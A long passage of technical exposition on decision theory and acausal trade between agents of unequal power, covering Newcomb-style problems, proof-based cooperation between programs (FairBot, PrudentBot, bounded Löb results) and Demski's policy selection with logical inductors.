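If the weak agent only guesses, no offer is large enough to make the trade worthwhile. The trade also fails if *b* is less than *c*, however accurate the prediction. Doubt about whether the partner exists lowers the offer's expected value further. If the chance that the partner exists is one half, an offer of 2 for a cost of 1 is not enough, even from a perfect predictor.

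The entry's phrase "close enough in power" is misleading about material resources, because the condition depends only on the ratio of *b* to *c*. If the strong agent gives up 0.01 and receives 0.02, the required accuracy is 0.75, the same as when it gives up 1 and receives 2. A weak agent with very little to offer can still trade if it asks the strong agent to give up even less. The two sides would have to bargain over how to divide the gain.

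The claim about prediction needs more correction. The entry says that agents might predict each other by knowing each other's source code, having similar minds, or running simulations of each other. More broadly, it says an agent may only need to know that the other is a powerful optimiser with a certain goal and a use for resources. A weak agent that knows nothing more specific can use only this last method. The entry argues that mutual cooperation is then optimal under certain assumptions, because if one agent could do best by defecting, so could the other, and both would end up worse off.

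That argument relies on symmetry, which is missing here. The strong agent can compute its partner's choice and the weak agent can't, so a reason for one to defect need not be a reason for the other. If the weak agent knows only that its partner is a powerful optimiser with plenty of computing power, it has good reason to expect that partner to reason its way to defection. To expect cooperation, it needs to know something about how this particular partner responds to what it computes.

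According to the entry, neither agent will cooperate if one is "stupid enough to defect" and the other is smart enough to predict this. The outcome is the same in the trade between a strong and a weak agent, though there the more capable agent defects and the less capable one predicts it.

### Backing out at the last moment

The objection that an agent could back out at the last moment is more serious for a strong agent than for T in the earlier example, because by then the strong agent knows what its partner has chosen.

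The usual reply is that a good predictor would foresee this. That still holds in the illustration, provided that *q* is the weak agent's accuracy about policies, because "cooperate until the partner's choice is settled, then defect" is a policy of defecting. If the weak agent recognises it as one with probability *q*, backing out is worth (1 − *q*)*b*, the same as planning to defect from the start. With *c* = 1, *b* = 2 and *q* = 0.9, backing out is worth 0.2 and cooperating is worth 0.8.

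Some policies may be harder to recognise than others, however. The strong agent could search for a way of defecting that the weak agent mistakes for cooperation, and its extra computing power makes the search easier. In the same example, disguised defection does better than cooperation if the disguise works more than 40% of the time. With *b* = 10 the threshold rises to 80%, so a better offer gives the weak agent some protection. The weak agent's accuracy should therefore be measured against the best disguise the strong agent can find, where it may be much lower than against a typical defector.

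A weak agent can protect itself by refusing to deal with anyone whose reasoning it can't follow. It will then also refuse honest strong agents whose reasons are complicated, like the agent in Drescher's problem that takes one box for reasons the predictor can't understand. An agent that wants to trade with weaker partners should therefore keep its reasons simple enough for them to follow.

The objection also has a form that involves no deception. Suppose the strong agent has sincerely decided to cooperate and the weak agent has correctly foreseen this. When the time comes to pay, paying costs the strong agent *c* and brings it nothing. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* defends the causal view that an agent directly controls only its present act and should treat its future acts "like the acts of another agent". On this view, an earlier decision to cooperate does not bind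 the agent later. The agent can do as well as possible in its situation at each stage and still do badly overall, as the two players do in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

This position is coherent, but it does not let the strong agent keep both the benefit and the money. If the weak agent knows that the strong agent accepts this view, it will expect defection. An agent that reliably backs out cannot also have the trust of accurate predictors.

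Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. A driver offers a stranded traveller a lift out of the desert for $1,000, to be paid on arrival. The driver can't enforce payment but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the traveller is lying. If being rescued is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller, (2*q* − 1)*b* is $980,000, far more than the $1,000 cost. But once the traveller has reached town, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend not paying, because the rescue is already certain. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) claim in *Functional Decision Theory* that their theory does better than both in this problem.

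In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the traveller talks to the driver and predicts their own later choice in town by running a model of their future decision procedure. If the procedure returns "pay" in town, the model returned "pay" earlier as well, so the traveller could truthfully promise to pay. The traveller therefore has a reason to pay once in town, even though the lift is over.

Only part of this reasoning applies to the strong agent. The traveller's promise and later payment come from the same procedure, but the weak agent does not run a copy of the strong agent's procedure. The traveller also observed the rescue, while the strong agent calculated that its partner would cooperate, and UDT sets aside only observations. A strong agent that wants the deal needs a reason to pay that still holds after the calculation, and the weak agent must be able to establish, perhaps by proof, that the strong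 agent will act on that reason.

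## Agents that search for proofs about each other

Drescher's story leaves the reasoning of the agent and the predictor vague. Formal versions make both of them programs that know each other's code and act only on what they can prove. This lets us check exactly where the strong agent loses the million, and what a weak agent must prove before it can rely on a strong one.

### Acting on proofs

In proof-based UDT, a search for proofs replaces the "mathematical intuition" that Dai left unexplained. The agent has its own program, A, which returns 1 for taking one box and 2 for taking both. It also has a program for the whole problem, U, which contains the predictor and returns the agent's winnings. The agent starts with the highest possible winnings, $1,001,000, and looks for a proof that one of its actions implies that amount. If it finds none, it tries $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes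 the first action for which it finds a proof, and takes both boxes if it finds no proof.

Suppose the predictor runs A. The code of U is then enough to prove "if A = 1, then U = 1,000,000" and "if A = 2, then U = 1,000", whatever A returns. The agent finds no proof for $1,001,000 but finds one for $1,000,000, so it takes one box.

The "if" in these statements can mislead an agent, because logic counts "if P, then Q" as true whenever P is false. If the agent will take both boxes, then "if A = 1, then U = 0" is true because A is not 1. An agent that found this statement first might take both boxes because of it, and that choice would make the statement true. Nesov calls such statements spurious in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012). They are one form of the problem Schwarz raised about supposing that a program returns something it does not. Soares and Fallenstein say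 there is no satisfactory theory for this problem.

Starting with the highest amount helps the agent avoid spurious proofs. If it found a spurious proof that some action implies $1,001,000, it would take that action and receive a different amount, which would contradict the proof. So no such proof exists if the axioms are consistent.

### An agent that trusts the predictor

Patrick LaVictoire, a co-author of the paper that introduced PrudentBot, worked through two cases. In both, one party uses Peano arithmetic (PA) and searches through proofs of any length, while the other uses ZFC set theory, which is stronger, but searches only through proofs up to some length *N*. The cases differ only in which party has which kind of power.

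Both cases depend on a lemma about programs that return 1 or 2 within a limited number of steps, about *N*. For any such program, provided ZFC can prove the time limit briefly, ZFC has a short proof that the program returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it returns 1. The proof has two parts:

1. ZFC can prove that PA is sound. So if PA proves that the program returns 1, then it does return 1.
2. If the program returns 1, it does so within the time limit. PA can prove this by writing out every step of the run, so a PA proof exists.

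The PA proof in part 2 is long because it follows the whole run, but there is a short ZFC proof that such a PA proof *exists*. The length of the ZFC proof grows roughly with the logarithm of *N*, or about the number of digits in *N*, which is only ten for a run of a billion steps. So a party with strong axioms and little time can establish what a party with weak axioms and unlimited time will find, without repeating the work.

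In the first case, the agent searches the ZFC proofs and the predictor searches the PA proofs. The predictor stops when it proves that the agent takes one box or that it takes both. It fills the opaque box if it has proved one-boxing and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent reasons as follows:

1. By the lemma, A = 1 if and only if PA proves that A = 1. The predictor fills the box exactly when it finds such a proof.
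2. So if A = 1, then U = 1,000,000. For large enough *N*, this proof is short enough for the agent to find.
3. The agent looks for $1,001,000 first. Suppose it found a proof that taking both boxes implies that amount. It would take both boxes, PA would prove this, and the predictor would leave the opaque box empty. The agent would get $1,000, and ZFC would have contradicted itself. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no such proof. The same argument rules out proofs that one-boxing implies $1,001,000 or that two-boxing implies $1,000,000.
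4. The first proof the agent finds is therefore the one in step 2, so it takes one box. Its run is finite, so PA proves this too, and the predictor fills the box.

Here the predictor can compute the agent's choice, but the agent can't run the predictor's search. The agent knows only that the prediction will be correct, which is enough to link the contents of the box to its own action.

### An agent that simulates the predictor

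In the second case, the two parties swap methods. The predictor searches ZFC proofs up to length *N*, and the agent searches all PA proofs. The agent's search has no length limit, so it needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a search will ever succeed.

1. The predictor's program stops after a limited number of steps, so PA can prove what it outputs by following the run.
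2. Suppose the output is "one box". PA then proves that the opaque box is full, and so proves "if A = 2, then U = 1,001,000". The agent looks for that amount first, finds the proof and takes both boxes.
3. Suppose the output is "two boxes". PA then proves that the opaque box is empty. The agent finds no proof for $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, but it does find "if A = 2, then U = 1,000", and takes both boxes.
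4. By the lemma, now applied to the predictor's own program, ZFC has a short proof of all this. The predictor finds it, concludes that the agent will take both boxes, and leaves the opaque box empty.

The agent starts treating the prediction as fixed in step 1, when it proves a statement about the box that does not refer to its own action. It then takes that statement as given in everything it proves about its winnings.

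| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searches | ZFC proofs up to length *N* | All PA proofs |
| Predictor searches | All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length *N* |
| What the agent proves about the opaque box | It is full if and only if the agent takes one box | It is empty |
| Result | One box, $1,000,000 | Both boxes, $1,000 |

Stronger axioms would not get this agent the million, although the commenter who accepted that it may be right to take both boxes did so because PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent. If the predictor output "one box", the agent could still compute that output, prove that taking both boxes would yield $1,001,000, and take them. A sound predictor therefore never outputs "one box" for this agent, whatever the agent's axioms imply about ZFC.

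Another commenter pointed out that LaVictoire had underestimated the length of the PA proofs. A PA proof that follows a program's run in the obvious way lists the contents of the program's memory after each step. After *n* steps the memory may hold about *n* symbols, so the whole proof needs roughly *n*² symbols instead of a fixed multiple of *n*. The commenter called this unimportant, and it makes no difference here because the party that uses PA has no limit on proof length. It would matter if both parties had limits, because the larger limit would have to exceed the smaller by much more than a constant factor.

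LaVictoire avoided such questions about length in a follow-up, *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, which credits the original idea to Jessica Taylor and puts no limit on either agent. One agent uses ZFC with a halting oracle. The other uses PA plus every true statement of the form "all whole numbers have property P", where a finite calculation can check P for any number. The statement that PA is consistent has this form, because it amounts to saying that no number encodes a PA proof of a contradiction. Searching this extended system takes an oracle one level above the halting oracle.

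The same lemma holds for any statement that combines such universal claims using "and", "or" and "not". If a universal claim is true, it is an axiom of the richer system, and if it is false, the system can refute it with a counterexample. As before, the agent takes one box when it has ZFC and the predictor has the richer system, and takes both when they swap systems. The strong agent still loses the million even though both parties now have far more power than any real computer, so the loss doesn't come from a shortage of computing power on either side.

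### Deciding before the prediction is known

Nesov had earlier proposed the diagonal method, a way for the agent to avoid settling the predictor's output too soon. It is named after the standard proof that no program can predict, for every program, whether that program will halt. If such a predictor existed, a program could run it on its own code and then do the opposite of what it predicted.

An agent can use the same trick on its own reasoning. Before choosing, it checks whether its axioms prove that it will *not* take some action, and if they do, it takes that action. Taking the action would make the proven statement false, so no such proof exists if the axioms are sound. The agent therefore never has to act on this rule, but the rule keeps it from proving in advance that it won't take a particular action.

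An agent without an oracle can only run this check for a limited time. Suppose the genuine statements about its winnings have proofs of length *L*. A genuine statement, "if A = 1, then U = 1,000,000", and a spurious one, "if A = 1, then U = 0", together imply that A is not 1, and the proof of this is only slightly longer than 2*L*. If the agent checks all proofs up to this length, it can be sure not to find a spurious statement of that kind before it decides. A commenter, endoself, pointed out that a longer check changes the agent's code, which might increase *L*. Nesov agreed and said the method needs an upper limit on *L* that holds however long the check is.

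Nesov applies the method to Drescher's problem by having the predictor search for a proof that the agent takes one box. If the predictor finds none, it expects two-boxing. The agent adopts the rule that it will take both boxes if it deduces within its first *M* steps of reasoning that the predictor has output "one box". A sound predictor's output of "one box" can't be wrong, so the agent can't deduce this within *M* steps. It may still be able to prove that if it takes one box, the predictor expects one box. Nesov hopes that the agent will find this proof early and act on it, keeping its deliberation short and simple enough for the predictor to follow.

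Dai objected that if the predictor outputs "one box", the agent must be able to prove this by running the predictor's program. Nesov replied that the agent decides before it can find that proof, because *M* is very small compared with the number of steps the agent could take. This gives the agent something like the concept of "stop thinking" that Slepnev had found missing from UDT. But someone still has to choose *M*, and if it is too small, the check may end before the agent has found the conditional proof. If it is too large, the agent has time to simulate the predictor.

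Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world were opponents it should avoid predicting. Nesov admitted that he had not given a complete decision procedure. He suggested that the agent might treat all facts this way, keeping them unpredictable on their own but predictable given its own choice. He thought this might be what it means to control a fact. He listed a formal proof that both the agent and the predictor settle on one-boxing as an open problem.

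### Two programs that each wait for a proof

LaVictoire's agents look for the largest amount they can prove they will get. FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues study, plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a program whose code it can read, and searches only for a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

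Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though they seem bound to defect because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate before it does so itself. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and none at first gave the right answer for a valid reason.

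The explanation is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. It states that if PA proves "if PA proves P, then P is true", then PA proves P. PA therefore cannot prove that its own proofs can be trusted, except for statements it proves anyway. Critch gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If PA could prove "if PA proves the Riemann hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", then PA would prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

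Let A now stand for "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B for "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". Barasz and colleagues, who credit Slepnev with the original result, argue in three steps:

1. From the code of the two programs, PA proves "if PA proves A, then B" and "if PA proves B, then A".
2. If PA proves "A and B", then it proves each of them separately. So PA proves "if PA proves 'A and B', then A and B".
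3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Each FairBot finds its half of this proof and cooperates. Neither has to move first, because they only need to show that a proof of cooperation would make them cooperate.

When FairBot cooperates, it has already proved that its partner will cooperate. The strong agent in the earlier trade also knew that its partner would cooperate, but it defected. FairBot cooperates because its code allows no other response to the proof, and its partner can read that code. A program that defected whenever it proved its partner would cooperate would never find such a proof about FairBot.

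Critch considers the causal objection to this. If two FairBots run on separate computers and print their choices at the same moment, nothing one prints can affect the other, so each seems to have a reason to print "defect". He replies that no program can defect while FairBot cooperates with it, so the outcome that would make defection attractive is not available. This is a good reason to *be* a FairBot, but it is less clear that it gives an agent a reason to cooperate if the agent has already found the proof and, unlike FairBot, can reconsider.

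The same point limits what the predictor can do about Drescher's problem. One suggestion was to give the predictor a rule like FairBot's, so that it fills the opaque box only if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. Slepnev thought that a proof-based UDT agent would still take both boxes, and that to take only one it would also have to restrict itself to one kind of proof. If he is right, the strong agent has to change.

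### Unequal axioms

FairBots do not need equally strong axioms to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues give a sufficient condition, which is that the two proof systems share a core that is strong enough for the Löb argument and can prove that both systems include it. A FairBot that uses PA can therefore cooperate with one that uses a much stronger system. The two systems may even contradict each other, for example if one assumes that PA is consistent and the other assumes that it is not.

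The condition guarantees cooperation but not safety. A weak agent can safely use modest axioms, but false axioms can lead it to cooperate with an opponent that defects. For example, a FairBot's axioms might include the false claim that PA is inconsistent, while its opponent cooperates only if PA proves a contradiction. The FairBot can prove that this opponent cooperates, so it cooperates, but the opponent defects.

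A stronger proof system is useful for exploiting programs that always cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and a proof in PA+1 (PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent) that its opponent defects against a program that always defects.

PrudentBot needs the extra axiom to prove that FairBot defects against an unconditional defector. FairBot defects there because it searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate and finds none. Proving that it will find none requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove itself. If PrudentBot used PA for both proofs, it could no longer cooperate even with a copy of itself. In the earlier trade, the strong agent had to tell a conditional cooperator from an unconditional one before it could safely defect. Telling them apart by proof can require stronger axioms than cooperating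 does.

Cooperation can also fail because a partner is too hard to prove things about. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of programs called WaitFairBot, numbered by *K*. Each is a form of FairBot whose cooperation depends on a true consistency statement that a partner can prove only with axioms more than *K* levels above PA. Any program of the kind they study that defects against unconditional defectors fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once *K* is large enough. So a strong agent can be willing to cooperate and still fail to reach a deal, because its partner can't prove the facts its willingness depends on.

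### Unequal proof budgets

The original FairBot searches proofs of any length, which no real program can do. Critch replaced it with a program that searches only proofs of up to *k* characters, and proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. This theorem implies that two such FairBots cooperate if *k* is large enough.

His main result covers programs with different designs and different budgets. The programs must be "fair", meaning that each cooperates whenever it can find, within its budget, a proof that the other cooperates with it. Each budget is a basic allowance, *m* for one program and *n* for the other, plus an amount that grows with the length of the opponent's code. For any two fair programs, there is a threshold such that both cooperate whenever *m* and *n* are above it, even if *m* and *n* are far apart.

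The weaker program can do this without repeating the stronger program's search. It only has to prove that the stronger program would cooperate if it found a certain short proof, and that such a proof exists. In Critch's derivation, the length of the proofs depends on the budgets only through their logarithms, except for a component that depends on a lower limit common to both. A budget of 10¹⁰⁰ characters for the stronger program adds fewer than 700 characters to the proof the weaker program needs.

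The proof system must also have a compact notation for large numbers and allow abbreviations, and a proof that some other proof exists must not be too much longer than the original. Critch thinks practical theorem-provers could satisfy the last condition.

He does not calculate the threshold, however. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists its size as an open problem and proposes starting by recording the smallest budget at which two specific programs cooperate. Levine also says that someone still has to establish one condition of Critch's bounded theorem for a specific proof system, and that a "repaired" version of the cooperation argument should then give an explicit threshold. We know that a weak program can have a large enough budget to cooperate with a strong one, but not yet whether any realistic budget is large enough.

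Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed check so far in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They chose a particular proof system based on PA and used the proof-checking software Lean to verify how pairs of programs with limited budgets play against each other. They confirmed that bounded FairBots, which they call DupocBots ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), cooperate with each other for every sufficiently large *k*. Their main results table gives both programs in a pair the same budget, so the case for cooperation between programs with unequal budgets still rests mainly on Critch's theorem.

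When DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent *defects*, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, getting nothing in return. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot. The proof system treats the two actions symmetrically, so exchanging them in a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs therefore always take opposite actions against each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. This holds for every search budget, so a weak agent that cooperates by default can't protect itself by searching longer. It does better to require a proof of cooperation.

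### Proving that a search has failed

Some programs cooperate because they have found a proof, and others because they have searched for one and failed. The second kind can be much harder to verify. Duclaux and colleagues show why with a program that searches, with budget *k*, for a proof that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Finding such a proof would make the proof false, so in a sound system the search fails and the program defects. Now suppose that whenever a search with budget *k* failed, there were also a proof within budget *k* of what the program then does. This program's search would have found the proof that it defects, which contradicts the search having failed. Proving that a search has failed can therefore require a larger budget than the search itself.

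This leaves the outcomes of some simple pairings unknown. One program cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, which it identifies by searching for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot. Against DupocBot, the search fails and the program cooperates. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove, within the same limit on proof length, that the program will cooperate. Whether it can depends on an unsolved problem about how long a proof system's shortest proof that it contains no *short* contradiction must be. Either both programs cooperate, or DupocBot defects against a partner that cooperates.

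PrudentBot dealt with failed searches by moving to stronger axioms. Duclaux and colleagues point out that, with limited budgets, there is "no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget". This favors the strong agent, which can prove that a weak partner's search failed if its own budget is large enough. In the worst case, it has to check every possible proof up to the partner's limit, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with that limit. A weak agent can't do the same for a strong partner. It can verify that a strong agent will cooperate if it finds a certain short proof, but may be unable to verify that it will cooperate after a long search fails. A strong agent that wants weak partners should therefore make its cooperation depend on a proof it can find.

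### Stability and hidden code

Mutual cooperation between two FairBots is an equilibrium, because neither side could do better by replacing its own program. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight kinds of program in which the more successful kinds became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation. In some, only DupocBot survived, but in most it survived alongside programs that always cooperate and programs that copy what their opponent would do against a cooperator. The unconditional cooperators were safe only alongside these other programs, because defectors can invade a population made up entirely of unconditional cooperators. By contrast, none of the eight programs earns more against DupocBot than another DupocBot does.

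Two of the pairings in the simulation depend on the unsolved problem about failed searches. When the researchers made the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations still reached full cooperation. But every program in these simulations had the same budget and could read its opponent's code exactly. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that the perfectly reliable exchange of code is artificial, and it is an even stronger assumption for agents that never have contact.

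Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens when each program sees only part of the other. They say a player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always swap its program for one that acts differently but looks the same to its opponent. If both players can do this, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game without code-reading, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

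A trade fails if the strong agent can show the weak agent one program and run another. The weak agent can respond only to the program it sees, so its choice no longer depends on what the strong agent does, and the strong agent gains by defecting. A strong agent that searches for a disguise is looking for this kind of swap. Proofs protect the weak agent only if they are about the program that its partner will run.

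## Choosing a policy before working out the prediction

Nesov wanted the strong agent to act on an early proof, before it had time to simulate the predictor. If it finds no useful proof that early, it has no basis for choosing. An agent that can also assign probabilities to unproved statements can compare policies while it is still unsure what its partner will do. From 2017 onwards, several researchers tried to build such an agent from logical inductors.

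### How a logical inductor forms beliefs

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, observe that the dominant theories of rational choice assume an agent can carry out every relevant computation. Garrabrant and colleagues' logical inductor is an algorithm that doesn't need this assumption. It gets its probabilities from a kind of betting market, where each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The traders are simple programs that buy and sell by fixed rules, while a separate process keeps proving theorems. If a share costs 30 cents, the inductor gives that statement a probability of 30%. It sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Any lasting pattern of mistakes in the prices would let some trader do that, so such patterns have to disappear.

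The market runs in stages, and its beliefs tend to improve as it runs. It often learns to predict whether statements are true long before it has the resources to check them. An agent's choice is also a mathematical fact, since it is the output of a program. So a weak predictor that is a logical inductor can learn to forecast a strong agent's choice without running the agent's program, if the agent settles on one choice over a long series of problems.

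The obvious way to make decisions with a logical inductor is to run it for as long as possible and then take the action with the highest expected payoff. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes two difficulties with this. First, an agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take. It might believe that taking $10 would leave it worse off than taking $5, always take the $5, and never find out it was wrong. Second, the agent can't be updateless about computations, which is the strong agent's problem in Drescher's story.

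The usual remedy for false beliefs about untaken actions is exploration, in which the agent acts at random on rare occasions that nobody can foresee and observes the result. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (Diffractor, 2018) explains how this leads a strong agent to take both boxes. Suppose the agent usually takes one box in a long series of Newcomb's problems, and the predictor usually fills the opaque box. The predictor is too weak to foresee the exploration, so when the agent tries taking both boxes, it finds both full and learns that taking both pays $1,000 more. It takes both more and more often until the predictor stops filling the opaque box, and from then on the agent gets $1,000 a round.

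### A short run and a long run

Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed splitting the decision in two. Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the agent run the same inductor for a short time to choose a policy and for a long time to carry it out:

1. The agent runs the inductor for *f*(*n*) stages, where *f*(*n*) is much smaller than *n*. For example, *f*(*n*) could be the logarithm of *n*.
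2. Using these early beliefs, it picks the policy with the highest expected payoff. A policy here is a program that takes the inductor's beliefs after *n* stages and returns an action.
3. It runs the inductor for the full *n* stages and does whatever the policy says.

The predictor runs its own inductor for *g*(*n*) stages and fills the opaque box if it expects the agent to take one box. In the previous section's formal versions, the two parties also differed in the strength of their axioms. Here they differ mainly in how long their inductors run. Demski points out that the difference in axioms largely disappears, because a logical inductor that runs long enough learns to trust stronger proof systems.

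Suppose that *n* is 1,000,000, *g* is 1,000 and *f* is 20, which is roughly the base-2 logarithm of a million.

| Stage | Agent | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Chooses the policy "take one box, whatever I learn later" | Still running |
| 1,000 | Can now work out the prediction | Has worked out the agent's policy, and fills the box |
| 1,000,000 | Knows that the box is full, and takes only that box | Finished long ago |

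At stage 20 the agent can't know the prediction, because working it out takes about 1,000 stages. But it can expect the predictor to reconstruct a choice that took only 20 stages. So it treats the contents of the box as depending on its policy, and values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000. The predictor can't follow the agent's remaining 999,980 stages, but it doesn't need to, because this policy ignores their results.

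If the agent instead chose its policy at stage 5,000, it would already know the prediction and lose the million, as in Drescher's story. The strong agent can think for as long as it likes overall, provided it chooses its policy before the predictor has finished.

Demski also has the agent explore by occasionally picking a *policy* at random during the short run. A predictor that can follow the short run can foresee this exploration. When the agent tries taking both boxes, it finds the opaque one empty, so it no longer wrongly learns that taking both is better.

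The agent has very little information when it uses the short run to choose a policy. After 20 stages, the market may not yet trade in statements about a number as large as 1,000,000. The agent therefore evaluates each policy for an unspecified problem number *x* for which *f*(*x*) is 20. If *f* is the base-2 logarithm rounded up, *x* could be anything from 524,289 to 1,048,576. The policy can use the true number later.

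The figures in this example only illustrate the order of events. Demski's claims are about what the agent converges to as *n* grows, and nothing guarantees that an inductor has sensible beliefs about predictors after 20 stages.

### When the predictor is less than certain

A logical inductor is rarely completely certain, so the predictor needs a rule for how much money to put in the opaque box given its confidence. Demski considers two rules: the predictor could fill the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will one-box, or it could put in an amount proportional to its confidence.

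With the cutoff, the agent does best by one-boxing just over 95% of the time, using randomness the predictor can't foresee. The predictor then always fills the box, and the agent also collects the extra $1,000 nearly 5% of the time. That raises its average from $1,000,000 to almost $1,000,050. This is a poor gamble unless the agent knows the predictor's confidence very precisely, because a 1 in 20,000 chance of falling below the cutoff would cancel the gain.

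With the proportional rule, an agent that takes one box with probability *p* can expect $1,000 + $999,000 × *p*, which is $950,050 at 95%. This amount rises with *p*, so the agent does best by always taking one box.

The same difference appears in the trade where each side gives up 1 so that the other gains 2. If the weak agent cooperates whenever it is at least 95% confident that the strong agent will, the strong agent can cooperate 95% of the time and get 1.05 instead of 1, while the weak agent's payoff drops to 0.9. If the weak agent instead cooperates with a probability equal to its confidence, a strong agent that cooperates with probability *p* gets *p*, so it does best by always cooperating. A weak agent that can estimate probabilities well should prefer the proportional rule.

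### Facts the agent learns too early

Policy selection also answers Slepnev's version of counterfactual mugging, where a digit of pi replaces the coin. If calculating the digit takes longer than the short run, the agent chooses its policy while it still thinks either result is possible, so it pays. If the digit is easy enough to calculate that the agent knows it by stage 20, it refuses to pay.

If the function *f* grew more slowly, the agent would pay in more of these cases but take longer to settle on sensible policies. Demski regards this drawback as unavoidable. To pay when the case depends on an easily calculated digit, an agent has to take seriously possibilities that a short calculation would rule out.

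This separates policy selection from full logical updatelessness, under which the agent would set aside the results of *all* the relevant computations. Full logical updatelessness is much harder to achieve than ordinary updatelessness. An agent can write down in advance what to do if a coin lands heads or tails, but it can't do the same for every mathematical fact it might learn. It therefore has to leave the decision to a later version of itself that knows more and that it can't fully predict. *Doubts about Updatelessness* reports a growing suspicion that nobody can achieve the full version, as opposed to the partial one that policy selection provides.

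An agent may know some facts from the start. In another of Demski's examples, a creator wants an agent that will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. The creator inspects the agent's code and runs it only if it will predictably plant the flowers. The agent should choose to plant them, just as it should take one box, as long as it chooses before it knows whether it exists. But if it can tell from its axioms or its senses that it exists, it knows this before the short run begins, and no choice of *f* is early enough. An agent would have the same problem in a trade if its starting axioms included its partner's choice.

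### Two agents that both choose early

The predictor in these examples has no goals of its own. Demski also sketched what might happen in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents that use policy selection, though he said he didn't know what range of behaviour was possible.

He suggested that they might settle on a policy called NicerBot. A NicerBot estimates how likely the other player is to cooperate, then cooperates with a slightly higher probability. If both players only matched their estimates, they could get stuck at any level, including no cooperation. If instead each adds one percentage point and both start at 50%, they move to 51%, then 52%, and eventually to full cooperation.

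Demski noted that this isn't quite an equilibrium, because a player facing a NicerBot gains by cooperating slightly less. In the trade with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, suppose the NicerBot cooperates one percentage point more often than its partner. A partner that cooperates 99% of the time then gets full cooperation in return and earns 1.01 instead of 1, while the NicerBot earns 0.98. Demski thought the players might stay near this policy without settling on it exactly. So the outcome could be close to full cooperation, but nobody has proved that agents choosing early would reach it.

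All this assumes that the two agents choose their policies after equally long runs. Demski wrote that the situation would probably "shift dramatically" if their *f*(*n*) differed, but did not pursue this. The boxes suggest part of the answer. Suppose one agent chooses at stage 20 and the other at stage 500. The later chooser can work out the earlier one's policy and treat it as fixed. It will defect if that policy is to cooperate unconditionally, but will cooperate about 99% of the time if the policy is NicerBot. The earlier chooser is therefore safe with a conditional policy, but it has to recognize the value of such a policy after only 20 stages. It might also use its head start to demand better terms, which gives both agents a reason to choose sooner and can lead to a commitment race.

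The weak agent also has to be able to predict what the policy will do. By reconstructing the short run, it learns which program the strong agent will use, but not what that program will return after a million stages. "Cooperate whatever I learn" is easy to predict, but a program that leaves every decision to the long run may not be. Demski would have liked good policies to have some structure that made them "legible", but his method searches through programs of every kind.

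In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski became more pessimistic about dealings between agents that choose their policies early. Players usually learn what to expect of each other from experience of earlier rounds, real or imagined. Demski argued that even FairBot fits this pattern, because its behaviour, when calculated step by step, resembles that of a player that cooperates until the other side defects and then never cooperates again. An agent that chooses early gives up most of this experience, and Demski argued that UDT cannot coordinate without it.

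When two agents both set aside what they know before choosing a policy, they may be left with different beliefs. Each may then choose a policy that would work well with the partner it imagines but badly with its actual partner. This is a more serious problem for acausal trade than for Newcomb's problem, where only one side has to choose a policy.

### How early the agent should choose

Demski called policy selection "just a dirty trick", because it works only if somebody chooses *f* well, and his results don't show how to do that. The short run has to be long enough for the agent to make an informed choice, but must end before the agent learns something it would be better off not knowing.

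The weaker the predictor, the earlier the strong agent has to commit to a policy, and the harder it is to avoid both of these mistakes. If the predictor runs for 1,000 stages, the agent can think for a few hundred stages before choosing. If the predictor runs for only 30, the agent has to choose within 30 stages, when its beliefs may still be too poor for it to choose sensibly.

Stuart Armstrong suggested in a comment that the agent could look for problems of this kind at the beginning and decide what to do as soon as it found one. Demski replied that the inductor's initial beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognise them. The agent could also adopt the policy of waiting until it has thought for longer. But it could only know when waiting is wise if its early beliefs at least reflected how unreliable they are, and Demski wrote in a later post that logical induction gives essentially no guarantees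 about beliefs after a short run.

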